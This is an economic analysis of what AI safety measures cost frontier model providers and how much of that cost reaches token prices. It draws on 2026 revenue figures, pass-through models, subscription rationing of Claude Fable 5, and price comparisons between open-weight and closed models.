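The table estimates half a year of fixed safety costs for a company with Anthropic's revenue, personnel costs and computing costs in the first half of 2026. Those three totals are real, but the assumptions about safety are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff (2%, 5% or 15% of personnel costs) | 63 | 158 | 473 |
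| Computing for tests (0.1%, 0.5% or 2% of computing costs) | 9 | 45 | 179 |
| Outside assessors | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Red-teaming contracts and bug bounties | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Legal compliance | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 76 | 222 | 747 |
| Share of revenue | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Cost per million tokens, at average revenue of $5 | 2 cents | 7 cents | 23 cents |

The tenfold range comes mostly from the first two rows, staff and computing, which make up at least 87% of the total in every column. Better information about bounties or assessors' fees would therefore barely narrow the range, and it would help far more to know how many people work on safety.

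The middle estimate is $111 million a quarter. If that amount had stayed constant, its share of Anthropic's revenue would have fallen from 2.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 1.0% in the second and 0.7% in the third, because quarterly revenue grew from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion. It would have been 8% of the $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, although a company of that size would probably have spent less.

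The fall depends on assuming that spending stays constant. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% in the third quarter while revenue rose 47%. If the company had spent a constant fraction of its computing budget on tests, their cost would have risen by a fifth as a share of revenue.

The table also leaves out the cost of delay. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 5%, delaying it a week for more tests costs $65 million in revenue, before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers. That is nearly as much as the low estimate for the whole half-year. For a fast-growing company, delay could easily cost more than the tests themselves.

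### Why the split is a convention

The table treats safety staff as a distinct group, but much of a company's work serves both safety and sales. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for. It also makes the model more useful, which is why most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT. Economists call this a joint cost, and no measurement can divide it between the two purposes, just as a farmer who raises sheep for wool and meat can't measure how much of the feed went into each.

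Suppose a training program costs $100 million. A program aimed only at making a product people want would have cost $90 million, and one aimed only at safety would have cost $40 million. The incremental cost of safety is $10 million, the amount the company would save by dropping that aim. The stand-alone cost is $40 million. An accountant could defend any figure between the two. For example, combining the programs saves $30 million, and splitting that saving equally between the two aims would put the cost of safety at $25 million.

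Incremental cost is the right measure of the safety tax because the baseline is the same service without its safeguards. But calculating it requires knowing what a program that never existed would have cost, so even the company's own managers would have to guess at the $90 million.

The choice can matter more than everything in the table. If the company in the example spent $1 billion on training of this kind, the middle estimate would rise from 1.4% of revenue to 2.0% if it called 10% of that spending safety, and to 4.4% if it called half of it safety. A company can therefore report a large safety budget to regulators and a small one to investors without lying.

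Spending that looks like pure safety can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust among the purposes of outside assessments, and trust helps sell models. Legal work also combines safety with other purposes. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic about privacy and data protection as well as product safety and security, according to Franzen. A company that sold its models without any safeguards would still need lawyers to answer the privacy questions.

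### What survives the ambiguity

Some limits on safety spending hold however a company divides its joint costs. Anthropic's personnel costs were 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so its safety staff's pay was at most 19% of revenue. If safety staff accounted for a tenth of personnel costs, their pay was 1.9% of revenue.

A tighter limit applies to the cost of safeguards that run on every request. Sacra puts Anthropic's computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. If that total includes all the computing used to serve customers, a safeguard with a 1% overhead cost at most $186 million, or 0.6% of revenue. This limit holds however much of the computing went to research, because any research in the total makes the true figure smaller.

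The weakest assumption is that the computing figure is complete. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of the cost of serving those customers might be in another category. A more cautious limit counts all operating costs as the cost of serving customers, in which case the 1% safeguard would cost at most $342 million, or 1.0% of revenue.

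The same figures give a lower bound on the average markup. Revenue was at least 1.77 times the computing cost of serving customers, or at least 0.96 times under the cautious assumption, a bound too low to be informative. The markup on one additional token could be different, because that token could cost well above the average if Anthropic had to rent short-term capacity to produce it.

Changes in a company's reported safety spending are easier to interpret than the amount in any one year. A company that counted half its instruction training as safety every year might overstate the total, but a sharp fall in the reported amount would still suggest that it had cut something. This comparison is possible only if the company publishes the figure every year and keeps the same definition.

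## Working out how much of the cost reaches the price

The share of a safeguard's cost that customers pay depends on the seller's rivals and on how buyers react to a higher price. For some simple markets, economic theory gives exact shares, ranging from half the cost to more than all of it. Actual token prices often don't follow costs in any of these ways.

### The same cost in three markets

Suppose again that serving a million tokens costs $10 and a new classifier adds 10 cents, an overhead of 1%. The total serving cost, *k* = *c* + *s*, then rises from $10.00 to $10.10.

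Under perfect competition, many hosts sell the same open-weight model, buyers care only about price, and any host can add servers at the same cost. A host that charges more than *k* loses its customers and one that charges less loses money, so *p* = *k*. If every host adds the classifier, the price rises to $10.10 and the pass-through is 100%. If only one host adds it, the market price stays at $10.00, and that host must absorb the 10 cents or lose its customers. A safeguard can therefore raise prices by its full cost if the law requires it of every host, but it has no effect on prices if one host adopts it voluntarily.

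A monopolist has no rivals to undercut it. Hao and Merrill model an AI company this way in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), with demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. In simpler notation than theirs, the company can sell *Q* million tokens at a price of

*p* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* is how far the price must fall to sell another million tokens. The company's profit, before fixed costs, is (*a* − *bQ* − *k*) × *Q*. Profit is highest where selling slightly more would no longer increase it, which happens when *a* − 2*bQ* − *k* = 0. Solving for *Q* and putting the result back into the demand equation gives

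*p* = (*a* + *k*) / 2

Half of any increase in *k* therefore reaches the price. If *a* is $30, the classifier raises the price from $20.00 to $20.05. The company absorbs the other 5 cents because a larger increase would lose it more profit from lower sales than it gained from the higher price.

By the same formula, a safeguard can lower the price. If false positives make the model less useful, buyers will pay less for it and *a* falls. A drop in *a* from $30.00 to $29.80 would bring the price to $19.95, even though each token now costs more to serve. Anyone who compared only costs and prices would calculate a pass-through of minus 50%.

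Other sellers keep a constant percentage markup, so that *p* = *m* × *k*. With a markup of 2, the price rises by 20 cents, from $20.00 to $20.20, which is twice the classifier's 10-cent cost. A company might do this out of habit, but it is also the most profitable policy for a monopolist whose buyers are equally sensitive at every price. If sales fall by *e* percent for each 1% increase in price, the best markup is *e* / (*e* − 1), which is 2 when *e* is 2. Even though the price rises by more than the cost, the seller's profit falls by 1% because it sells 2% fewer tokens.

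The table also includes the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which would add $2.37 to a $10 serving cost.

| Market | Price with no safeguard | Price with 1% overhead | Price with 23.7% overhead | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing hosts that all add the classifier | $10.00 | $10.10 | $12.37 | 100% |
| Monopolist with straight-line demand | $20.00 | $20.05 | $21.19 | 50% |
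| Seller with a constant markup of 2 | $20.00 | $20.20 | $24.74 | 200% |

The monopolist and the constant-markup seller start with the same cost, price and price elasticity (each loses about 2% of its sales if it raises its $20 price by 1%). Their pass-through still differs fourfold, because buyers on a straight-line demand curve become more sensitive as the price rises. A company's markup and its customers' current price elasticity are therefore not enough to work out its pass-through, which also depends on how that elasticity changes with price.

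### Why token prices may not follow cost

These formulas assume that a company resets its price whenever its cost changes, but token prices tend to be round numbers that stay the same for months. In May 2026, the investor Tomasz Tunguz listed input and output prices of $2 and $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 (*The Unsustainable Subsidy*). Anthropic charged the same $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder, and for Opus 5, according to Outlook Business, although the three Opus models are unlikely to have cost exactly the same to serve.

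Suppose a company posts prices in whole dollars and a safeguard raises its ideal price by 10 cents. About nine times in ten, the posted price won't change. Otherwise, it will rise by a dollar, ten times the increase the company wanted. The average increase over hundreds of pricing decisions would be about right, but a company with a handful of models doesn't make that many.

Flat subscriptions hide the price of a token. A subscriber who pays $100 a month pays $2 per million tokens if they use 50 million, and $20 per million if they use 5 million. A provider could recover a 1% overhead by cutting usage limits by 1%, and few subscribers would notice. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a change in the other direction. In July 2026, OpenAI lowered the effective price of two models by making them use up subscription quotas more slowly, while keeping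 fees and quotas the same.

Many prices are also subsidized. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reports that investors' money has helped AI companies keep prices low, and that cheap consumer subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidized products. Businesses benefit too, since 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through personal plans.

A subsidy lowers the price but doesn't necessarily change the pass-through. Suppose the monopolist expects each million tokens it sells now to bring in $4 of later profit. It will set its price as if its costs were $4 lower, at $18 instead of $20, and a 10-cent safeguard will still add 5 cents to the price. The pass-through falls to zero only if the company holds a particular price, such as $20 a month, whatever the loss.

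Suppliers can also bear part of the cost. Microsoft reportedly provides computing to OpenAI at below-market rates. If the discount were 30%, a classifier that used 10 cents' worth of computing would cost OpenAI 7 cents and Microsoft the other 3.

### When computing is scarce

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) described demand for models as growing faster than computing capacity. For a provider in that position, the true cost of a classifier is the sales lost by using capacity to run it.

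If servers can produce 101 million tokens an hour without a classifier and 100 million with one, the classifier reduces output by a million tokens an hour. At $20 per million, the provider loses $20 in revenue, or 20 cents for every million tokens it still sells. The usual calculation puts the classifier's cost at only 10 cents per million, because it takes a percentage of the serving cost. At full capacity, the cost of an overhead is a percentage of the price instead, and a high markup makes the difference large.

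The provider could raise its price until demand fits the remaining capacity. On the straight-line demand curve above, selling 1% fewer tokens means charging about 10 cents more. The provider could instead keep its price and ration the model by tightening usage limits or leaving the model out of cheaper plans.

If capacity fixes the number of tokens a provider can sell, customers bear none of the cost of safeguards that use no scarce computing, such as human review. The provider's most profitable price is the highest one at which it can sell all its tokens. Paying reviewers reduces its profit but doesn't change that price.

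### Fable 5 in Claude subscriptions

Anthropic rationed Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. It included the model in its paid subscriptions for two weeks from its release on June 9. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits at API prices. Anthropic planned to return Fable 5 to the subscriptions once it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

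Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, including its most capable version, Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Subscribers' access to Fable 5 | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Included until June 22 | |
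| June 12 | Suspended | US export controls |
| June 26 | Still suspended | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 and announces its prices |
| July 1 | Included until July 7, for up to half of weekly usage limits | US lifts the controls on June 30 |
| July 8 | Extended to July 12 | Backlash from users |
| About July 9 | | General release of GPT-5.6 |
| July 12 | Extended to July 19 | OpenAI temporarily lifts one of its own usage limits |
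| July 20 | Included in Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of weekly limits; credits only on Pro and Team Standard | |

Many observers attributed the reversal to competition. The programmer Simon Willison argued that Sol had made Anthropic's plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model (Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also names competition as the likely reason and describes Sol as performing similarly at a third of the cost.

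The dates only partly support this. Anthropic first extended access about a day before GPT-5.6's general release, and Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) attributes that extension to the backlash. But Anthropic and its customers had known GPT-5.6's prices since the June preview, so the threat of competition could have contributed to both the backlash and the extension.

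A bigger problem is that Anthropic had intended from the start to bring Fable 5 back into its subscriptions. GPT-5.6 may have made that happen sooner, but estimating how much sooner would require knowing how much spare capacity Anthropic had each week. Willison (2026) noted that the company had wanted to learn more about demand and its available computing before committing. By July 20 it had several weeks of usage data. Some of the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing that quarter may also have gone to serving Fable 5.

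The final terms suggest that capacity still mattered. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the phased launch on unexpectedly high demand. Limiting Fable 5 to half of each subscriber's weekly allowance and leaving it out of the $20 Pro plan would both save computing, but the second also gives Pro subscribers a reason to upgrade to a $100 plan. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that the same rules applied to Fable 5.2 in November, so they weren't just a temporary measure for the summer.

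Subscribers' effective price changed even where their fee did not, and by more than a 1% overhead can explain. Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code, its coding tool, by 50% until July 19. When the higher limits ended, a Max subscriber who used their whole Fable allowance in the tool got a third less for the same fee, a 50% increase in the effective price. Pro subscribers received a one-time credit of $100, enough for two million output tokens at Fable 5's API price.

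Fable 5's API price stayed at $10 and $50, even after Sol came out at $5 and $30. In September, Anthropic kept those rates for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached tokens by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This history is good evidence that capacity, and probably competition, affected which subscribers could use Fable 5 and how much, but it is much weaker evidence that either one set the price of a token.

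### Looking for a cost change on an unchanged model

To measure pass-through directly, an analyst needs a case where the cost of a safeguard changes on a known date while the model stays the same. One who compares different models could wrongly conclude that safeguards lower prices. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model, but it cost 60% less than the restricted Mythos Preview, which Quartz (2026) lists at $25 and $125.

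OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 come closer to what is needed, although they did not involve safeguards. On July 29, OpenAI announced that improvements to the low-level software that runs its models had cut serving costs by 20%. The next day, it cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged.

Terra's price fell by as much as it would under a constant percentage markup, but Luna's price cut is too large for a 20% cost saving to explain. If Luna's cost fell by only 20% and the new price still covers it, the old price must have been at least four times the old cost. Otherwise, Luna's cost fell much further or OpenAI began selling it at a loss. The 20% figure also leaves out a separate gain of more than 15% that OpenAI reported in the efficiency of generating tokens. Together, the two would reduce costs by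 about 30%.

Competition was changing at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, not three weeks. Luna's new output price of $1.20 was just below the $1.50 that Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Willison (2026) promptly switched one of his sites from Flash-Lite to Luna.

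On August 21, OpenAI cut Sol's price too, by 20% for input and 33% for output, in a promotion lasting at least three months (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026)). Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) links the cut to growing competition. On August 20, Sol's customers would have appeared to have received none of July's savings, but the next day the output price fell by a larger percentage than the reported saving.

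Anthropic has changed Fable 5's safeguards on known dates without changing the model. On July 1, it added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. On August 7, it retrained its biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The API prices stayed at $10 and $50 after both changes.

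This doesn't show that the pass-through was zero, because Anthropic did not say how either change affected its computing costs. A retrained classifier may cost the same to run as the old one. The August change could even have raised the cost of serving Fable 5's customers, since Fable 5 now handled requests that used to go to Opus 5, which sells for half as much.

Anthropic's classifier overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%, the largest known fall in safeguard costs. If the full drop had applied to one model, the formulas above would predict a price cut of about 5% for the monopolist and 18% for the other sellers. No such cut is visible in the price of Opus. Tunguz dates the end of Anthropic's high prices to late 2025, before the company published the cheaper design in January 2026, and Opus still cost $5 and $25 in August 2026. The earlier cut, from the $15 and $75 of Opus 4, was far too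 large to come from classifiers, because removing a 23.7% overhead entirely would reduce the cost of serving a model by only 19%.

The lack of a price cut in January is weak evidence, though. The January results came from a shadow deployment, so the savings may have begun later. Anthropic also replaced Opus several times in those months, and a newer model that cost more to run could have offset the savings, leaving the price unchanged.

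Anthropic could measure the pass-through from its own records, which should show when the cheaper classifiers went live on each model and how much computing they saved. It would then compare the price of a model whose safeguards changed with that of a similar model whose safeguards did not:

pass-through = (change in first price − change in second price) / change in safeguard cost

Anthropic would have to use effective prices, which account for discounts, cached tokens and usage limits. It would also need to know whether its servers were full, because that determines whether to count the cost of the computing or the value of lost sales.

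Outsiders can measure pass-through more easily with cheap open-weight models. Basic screening costs about 7 cents per million tokens, which is too large a share of a 20-cent price to be lost in rounding. If a host began screening on a known date and raised its price from 20 cents to 27 while other hosts of the same model stayed at 20, its pass-through would be 100%. If it kept its price at 20 cents, it would be absorbing the cost, perhaps because it expected to lose customers by charging more.

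## Comparing prices across providers

Companies seldom change a safeguard on a known date while keeping everything else the same, so people who look for the safety tax in prices usually compare different providers at the same time. Closed models cost several times as much as open-weight models with similar test scores. The cost of safeguards can explain only a small part of this gap, even though closed models also tend to have more of them.

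### How large the gap is

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. They collected OpenRouter prices from July 2023 to December 2025 and measured intelligence with the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight tests of science, mathematics, coding and similar skills. They fitted formulas that predict the input prices of 152 models from the index and other features. The estimated discount for an open-weight model ranged from 85% to 91%, depending on the features in the formula. Demirer and colleagues again put it at about 90% in a 2026 journal article.

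However, the index alone accounts for only 10% of the variation in prices (on a logarithmic scale), and models with the same score can differ in price by a factor of 100.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data, but only from May to September 2025. They measured quality with GPQA, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the coding test LiveCodeBench, and LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Weighting each model by its usage, they found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Closed models nevertheless processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. They also give average prices for the summer of 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, an eightfold gap.

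These averages don't hold quality constant, since the open models people used scored about 10% lower on GPQA. When Nagle and Yue controlled for test scores, open models were 74% to 88% cheaper, depending on which tests they used. That makes closed models roughly four to eight times as expensive, a slightly smaller gap than Demirer and colleagues found.

The two studies agree, but both used OpenRouter prices and scores from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

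A later test with a different measure of quality supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Questions* (2026) scored 20 models on factual knowledge and recorded their OpenRouter prices in September and October 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini at about a fifth of the output price. Even so, more expensive models generally scored higher.

### List prices in late 2026

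The table gives output prices for eight models. The price of Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic, and the prices of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and one of its help pages. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) reports the price of GPT-6 Luna. The other four are median OpenRouter prices from *Beyond Questions*.

| Model | Maker | Open-weight? | Output price per million tokens | Date |
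|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | $50.00 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | No | $40.00 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | No | $10.00 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | No | $5.00 | September–October 2026 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | No | $2.00 | September–October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | No | $0.50 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | Yes | $0.42 | September–October 2026 |
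| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | Yes | $0.17 | September–October 2026 |

OpenAI charges 100 times as much for Astra as for Luna, so prices vary far more within one company than between the average open and closed model. No plausible difference in safeguards could produce that range. Luna also costs only slightly more than DeepSeek V3.2, which shows that a company can sell a closed model cheaply if it wants to. The average price gap between open and closed models therefore depends heavily on which closed models people buy.

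### Why the date matters

Prices in a comparison should come from the same date, because they can change quickly. Du fitted curves to 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models, which cost under $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. Models above $5 showed no clear trend. The fit was loose, with the curves accounting for 19% of the variation among cheap models and 31% among mid-priced ones. Du also grouped the models by price, which can hide a price cut that moves a model from one group to another.

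Most of the decline in prices comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the typical model's own price fell by about 7% a year, while the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Half of the decline at fixed capability came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that closed models usually keep their launch price. In an average week, sellers changed the price of 1.8% of closed listings and 5.5% of open-weight ones.

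If the price of a given capability falls 40% a year, it falls by about 1% a week on average. Comparing a new model with one released a month earlier could therefore introduce an error several times as large as a 1% safeguard overhead.

Competition has also increased. Du measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Stronger competition usually reduces markups, so prices could have fallen over those years even if safeguards had become more expensive.

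### A price regression that includes safeguards

Economists often compare complicated products with a hedonic regression, which splits a price into amounts attributable to the product's features. For a computer, the features might be processor speed and memory. For a language model, the regression could be

ln(price) = *α* + *β*₁ × capability + *β*₂ × ln(speed) + *β*₃ × ln(context length) + *β*₄ × open + *β*₅ × safeguards + *δ* + *ε*

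ln is the natural logarithm, *α* is a constant, *δ* is a separate constant for each month, and *ε* is the part of the price that the features don't explain. The safety tax would appear in *β*₅. If the safeguard score runs from 0 to 1, a *β*₅ of 0.01 means a service with the strongest safeguards costs about 1% more than an otherwise identical service with none.

| Variable | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
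|---|---|---|
| Price | Three parts input price to one part output price | Leaves out discounts and the number of tokens a task takes |
| Capability | One score estimated from many benchmarks | Test questions may have leaked into training data |
| Speed | Output tokens per second, measured from one location | Falls when the host is busy |
| Context length | Longest text the service accepts, in tokens | Can differ between hosts of the same model |
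| Open | 1 for an open-weight model, 0 for a closed one | Also reflects competition between hosts |
| Safeguards | Share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that the service blocks | Mixes classifiers with the model's own refusals |

Zhu uses the three-to-one price blend, which puts Fable 5.2 at $16 per million tokens. Output tends to be more expensive relative to input on more capable models, so a regression on input prices alone would make those models look cheaper than they are.

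Demirer and colleagues already include capability, context length and openness in their formulas, but not speed or safeguards. They find that a model with twice the context length costs 17% to 21% less, other things equal. Accepting longer texts surely doesn't make a model cheaper to run, so the coefficient must reflect something else that long-context models have in common. A safeguard coefficient could likewise reflect something other than the effect of safeguards on price.

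Capability is the most important variable to get right. Zhu estimated it for 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using ten older benchmarks to put early and recent models on one scale. Six of the ten showed signs of leaked test questions. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking but greatly changed the gaps between their capability estimates. In one version of the analysis, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks and 1.6 times as much without the six. A 1% overhead would affect price far less than that difference.

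The regression also needs more than one measure of safeguards. Safeguards can raise the price by adding to costs, lower it by blocking harmless work, or raise it by reassuring cautious customers. With only one safeguard variable, these effects could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero even if each is large. An analyst could send each service both dangerous requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, then enter the false positive rate as a separate variable. That would isolate the loss from blocked work, but the other safeguard coefficient would still combine the effects of cost and reassurance.

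### Why the safeguard coefficient is hard to trust

Even if every feature were scored perfectly, differences in markup could affect prices far more than safeguards do. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve without safeguards. One runs a classifier that adds 1% to its cost, and it charges three times its cost, or $6.06. The other has no classifier and charges 1.5 times its cost, or $3.00. A regression that omits markup would attribute the whole $3.06 difference to the classifier, as if safeguards doubled the price, when the classifier adds only 6 cents.

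More models from the same two companies wouldn't help, because each new model would have its maker's markup as well as its maker's safeguards. A few companies sell nearly all the models with strong safeguards, so a data set with hundreds of models may contain only a handful of useful comparisons.

An analyst could give each company its own constant, which removes any markup that all its models share. The estimate would then come from companies that guard some of their models more strongly than others. But companies generally put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, for which they may also charge a higher markup. (Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards, allow a cleaner comparison.)

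The shape of the price formula can cause a similar error. If the formula predicts a price of $25 for the most capable models but they sell for $40, and only those models have the safeguard, the safeguard's estimated effect on price will include much of the extra $15.

In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi points out that adding each model's maker to Demirer and colleagues' formula explains another 13% of the variation in price, more than the 10% that the Intelligence Index explains on its own. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of makers, because giving each of many companies its own constant improves the fit of a 152-model regression even if the companies don't matter. It still suggests that the effect of anything a company does across all its models, including safeguards, will be hard to separate from the effect of its brand.

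The sample is also much too small. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the effect of openness has a standard error of about 0.27. An equally precise estimate for safeguards would have a 95% margin of error from a 41% discount to a 68% premium. Detecting a 1% price effect four times out of five would take about 850,000 models, assuming that precision improves with the square root of the sample size. Even a 23.7% effect would take about 1,900 models, and OpenRouter had listed only 651 by December 2025. The number needed is probably higher, because strong safeguards are rarer than open parameters.

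### One open-weight model, several hosts

Comparing hosts of the same open-weight model avoids many of these problems. The hosts start with the same parameters, and only a host that also made the model has to recover the cost of training. An analyst can give each model its own constant on each date, so the regression compares only hosts selling the same model at the same time. This comparison doesn't work for closed models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft charge almost exactly what the maker charges.

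*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tested hosts of six open-weight models three times over 43 days. The most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest for the same model. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, with a typical correlation of −0.61 between price and delay, but they were no more accurate or reliable. The regression therefore has to control for speed. Otherwise, if a fast host also runs a classifier, the higher price it charges for speed could be wrongly attributed to the classifier.

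Hosts of the same model can also deliver different quality, partly because some compress the parameters to save computing. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host. A host that compresses its models may also skip safeguards, so its low price may have two causes. He et al. found one host that did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions but very badly on multi-step problems, so comparing the quality of hosts requires more than one test.

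Prices vary more in some markets than in others. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied late-2025 data from AI Ping, a platform with 29 hosts where DeepSeek and Qwen models were the most popular. They found that list prices often clustered near the maker's official price, while speed and context length varied more. If hosts copy an official price, each must pay for its safeguards out of its markup, and a regression will show no effect of safeguards on price, however much they cost.

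Li and colleagues mention that hosts can add different "safety wrappers", but safeguards are not one of the eight components in their formal description of a service. An analyst would have to measure them directly by sending every host the same dangerous and harmless requests, with OpenRouter's automatic switching between hosts turned off. Since the hosts run the same model, its trained refusals should be roughly the same everywhere. Large differences in blocking would suggest that a host had added safeguards, although compression or hidden instructions could also change the model's answers.

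A host's price also limits how much it can spend on safeguards. In He and colleagues' data, prices for the small model Llama 3.1 8B ran from about 2.5 cents to 22 cents per million tokens. Basic screening costs about 7 cents at retail prices, so the cheapest host can't be buying it for every request unless it is selling at a loss. The most expensive host could afford screening, but that would account for only about a third of the price difference.

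Comparing prices across providers is the best way for an outsider to estimate how much screening adds to the price of a cheap model. It is much less informative about closed models, whose makers can screen text far more cheaply with probes.

### A bound on the safeguards' share

A rough bound on the open-closed gap doesn't require a regression. Suppose a closed model costs $6 per million tokens and an equally capable open-weight model costs $1, and the open model's hosts spend nothing on safeguards. If the closed model's safeguards have an overhead of *h*, and the company passes the cost on in proportion, their part of the price is

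$6 × *h* / (1 + *h*)

If the safeguards add 1% overhead, they account for 6 cents, or about 1% of the $5 gap. The 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers would account for $1.15, or 23% of the gap. The safeguards would explain the whole gap only if they used five times as much compute as the model itself.

The result is nearly the same whichever study of the price gap is right. With prices of $10 and $1, which match the 90% discount in Demirer and colleagues' study, a 1% overhead still explains about 1% of the gap, and a 23.7% overhead explains 21%.

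The assumption that the company raises its price in proportion to its cost is generous. If its markup is 3, serving a million tokens costs it $2, and a 1% overhead adds about 2 cents. Raising the price by those 2 cents would explain only 0.4% of the gap. The overhead could still explain more than the assumption implies, because a company that posts round prices could occasionally raise its price by much more than its cost rose.

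Fixed safety spending could add more to the price than an efficient classifier does. The high estimate in the earlier worked example was 4.6% of revenue, which is 28 cents of a $6 price. If customers paid all of that plus the 1% overhead, safety would explain about 7% of the gap. With the middle estimate of 1.4% of revenue, it would explain about 3%.

The bound covers the cost of safeguards but not their effect on what buyers are willing to pay. False positives tend to lower a model's price, so they can't explain why closed models are more expensive. Some customers might pay extra for a well-guarded model. Safeguards would then explain more of the price gap, but the extra payment would be a benefit to the company rather than a tax.

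### What fills the rest of the gap

Competition between hosts holds down the price of open-weight models but not closed ones, which probably explains much of the price gap. If both models in the example cost $1 to serve, pricing the closed one at six times its serving cost would create the entire gap. If the closed model is larger and costs $2 to serve, three times would be enough. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing the serving cost.

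Part of the markup pays for training. Du puts training costs at $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. If each model sold 100 trillion tokens, recovering those costs would take $3.40 per million tokens for GPT-4.5 and 5 cents for DeepSeek-V3. That difference would account for two-thirds of a $5 price gap, or less than 7% if each model sold ten times as many tokens.

Du also estimated that models with 1% higher training costs had 0.43% higher prices. If that held, a 63-fold difference in training cost would go with a sixfold difference in price, which happens to match the gap that Nagle and Yue found. But the estimate comes from only 18 models, and its margin of error includes zero. Models that cost more to train also tend to be larger and more capable, so they cost more to run and customers will pay more for them. The relationship may therefore have little to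 do with recovering training costs.

Brand and habit also affect which models customers use. Nagle and Yue give the example of Qwen 235B, an open-weight model that beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA and LiveCodeBench and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. The possible reasons they list include the trouble of adapting software to a new model, the wish for an established supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and not knowing about the alternatives. Some buyers also wrongly believe that using an open-weight model makes their data public.

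Other buyers may have good reasons to pay more, because benchmarks miss qualities such as reliability, customer support and privacy. Nagle and Yue include safety among these unmeasured qualities, as does whoisnnamdi. If benchmarks overstate the quality of open-weight models, some of the measured price gap is an ordinary difference in quality.

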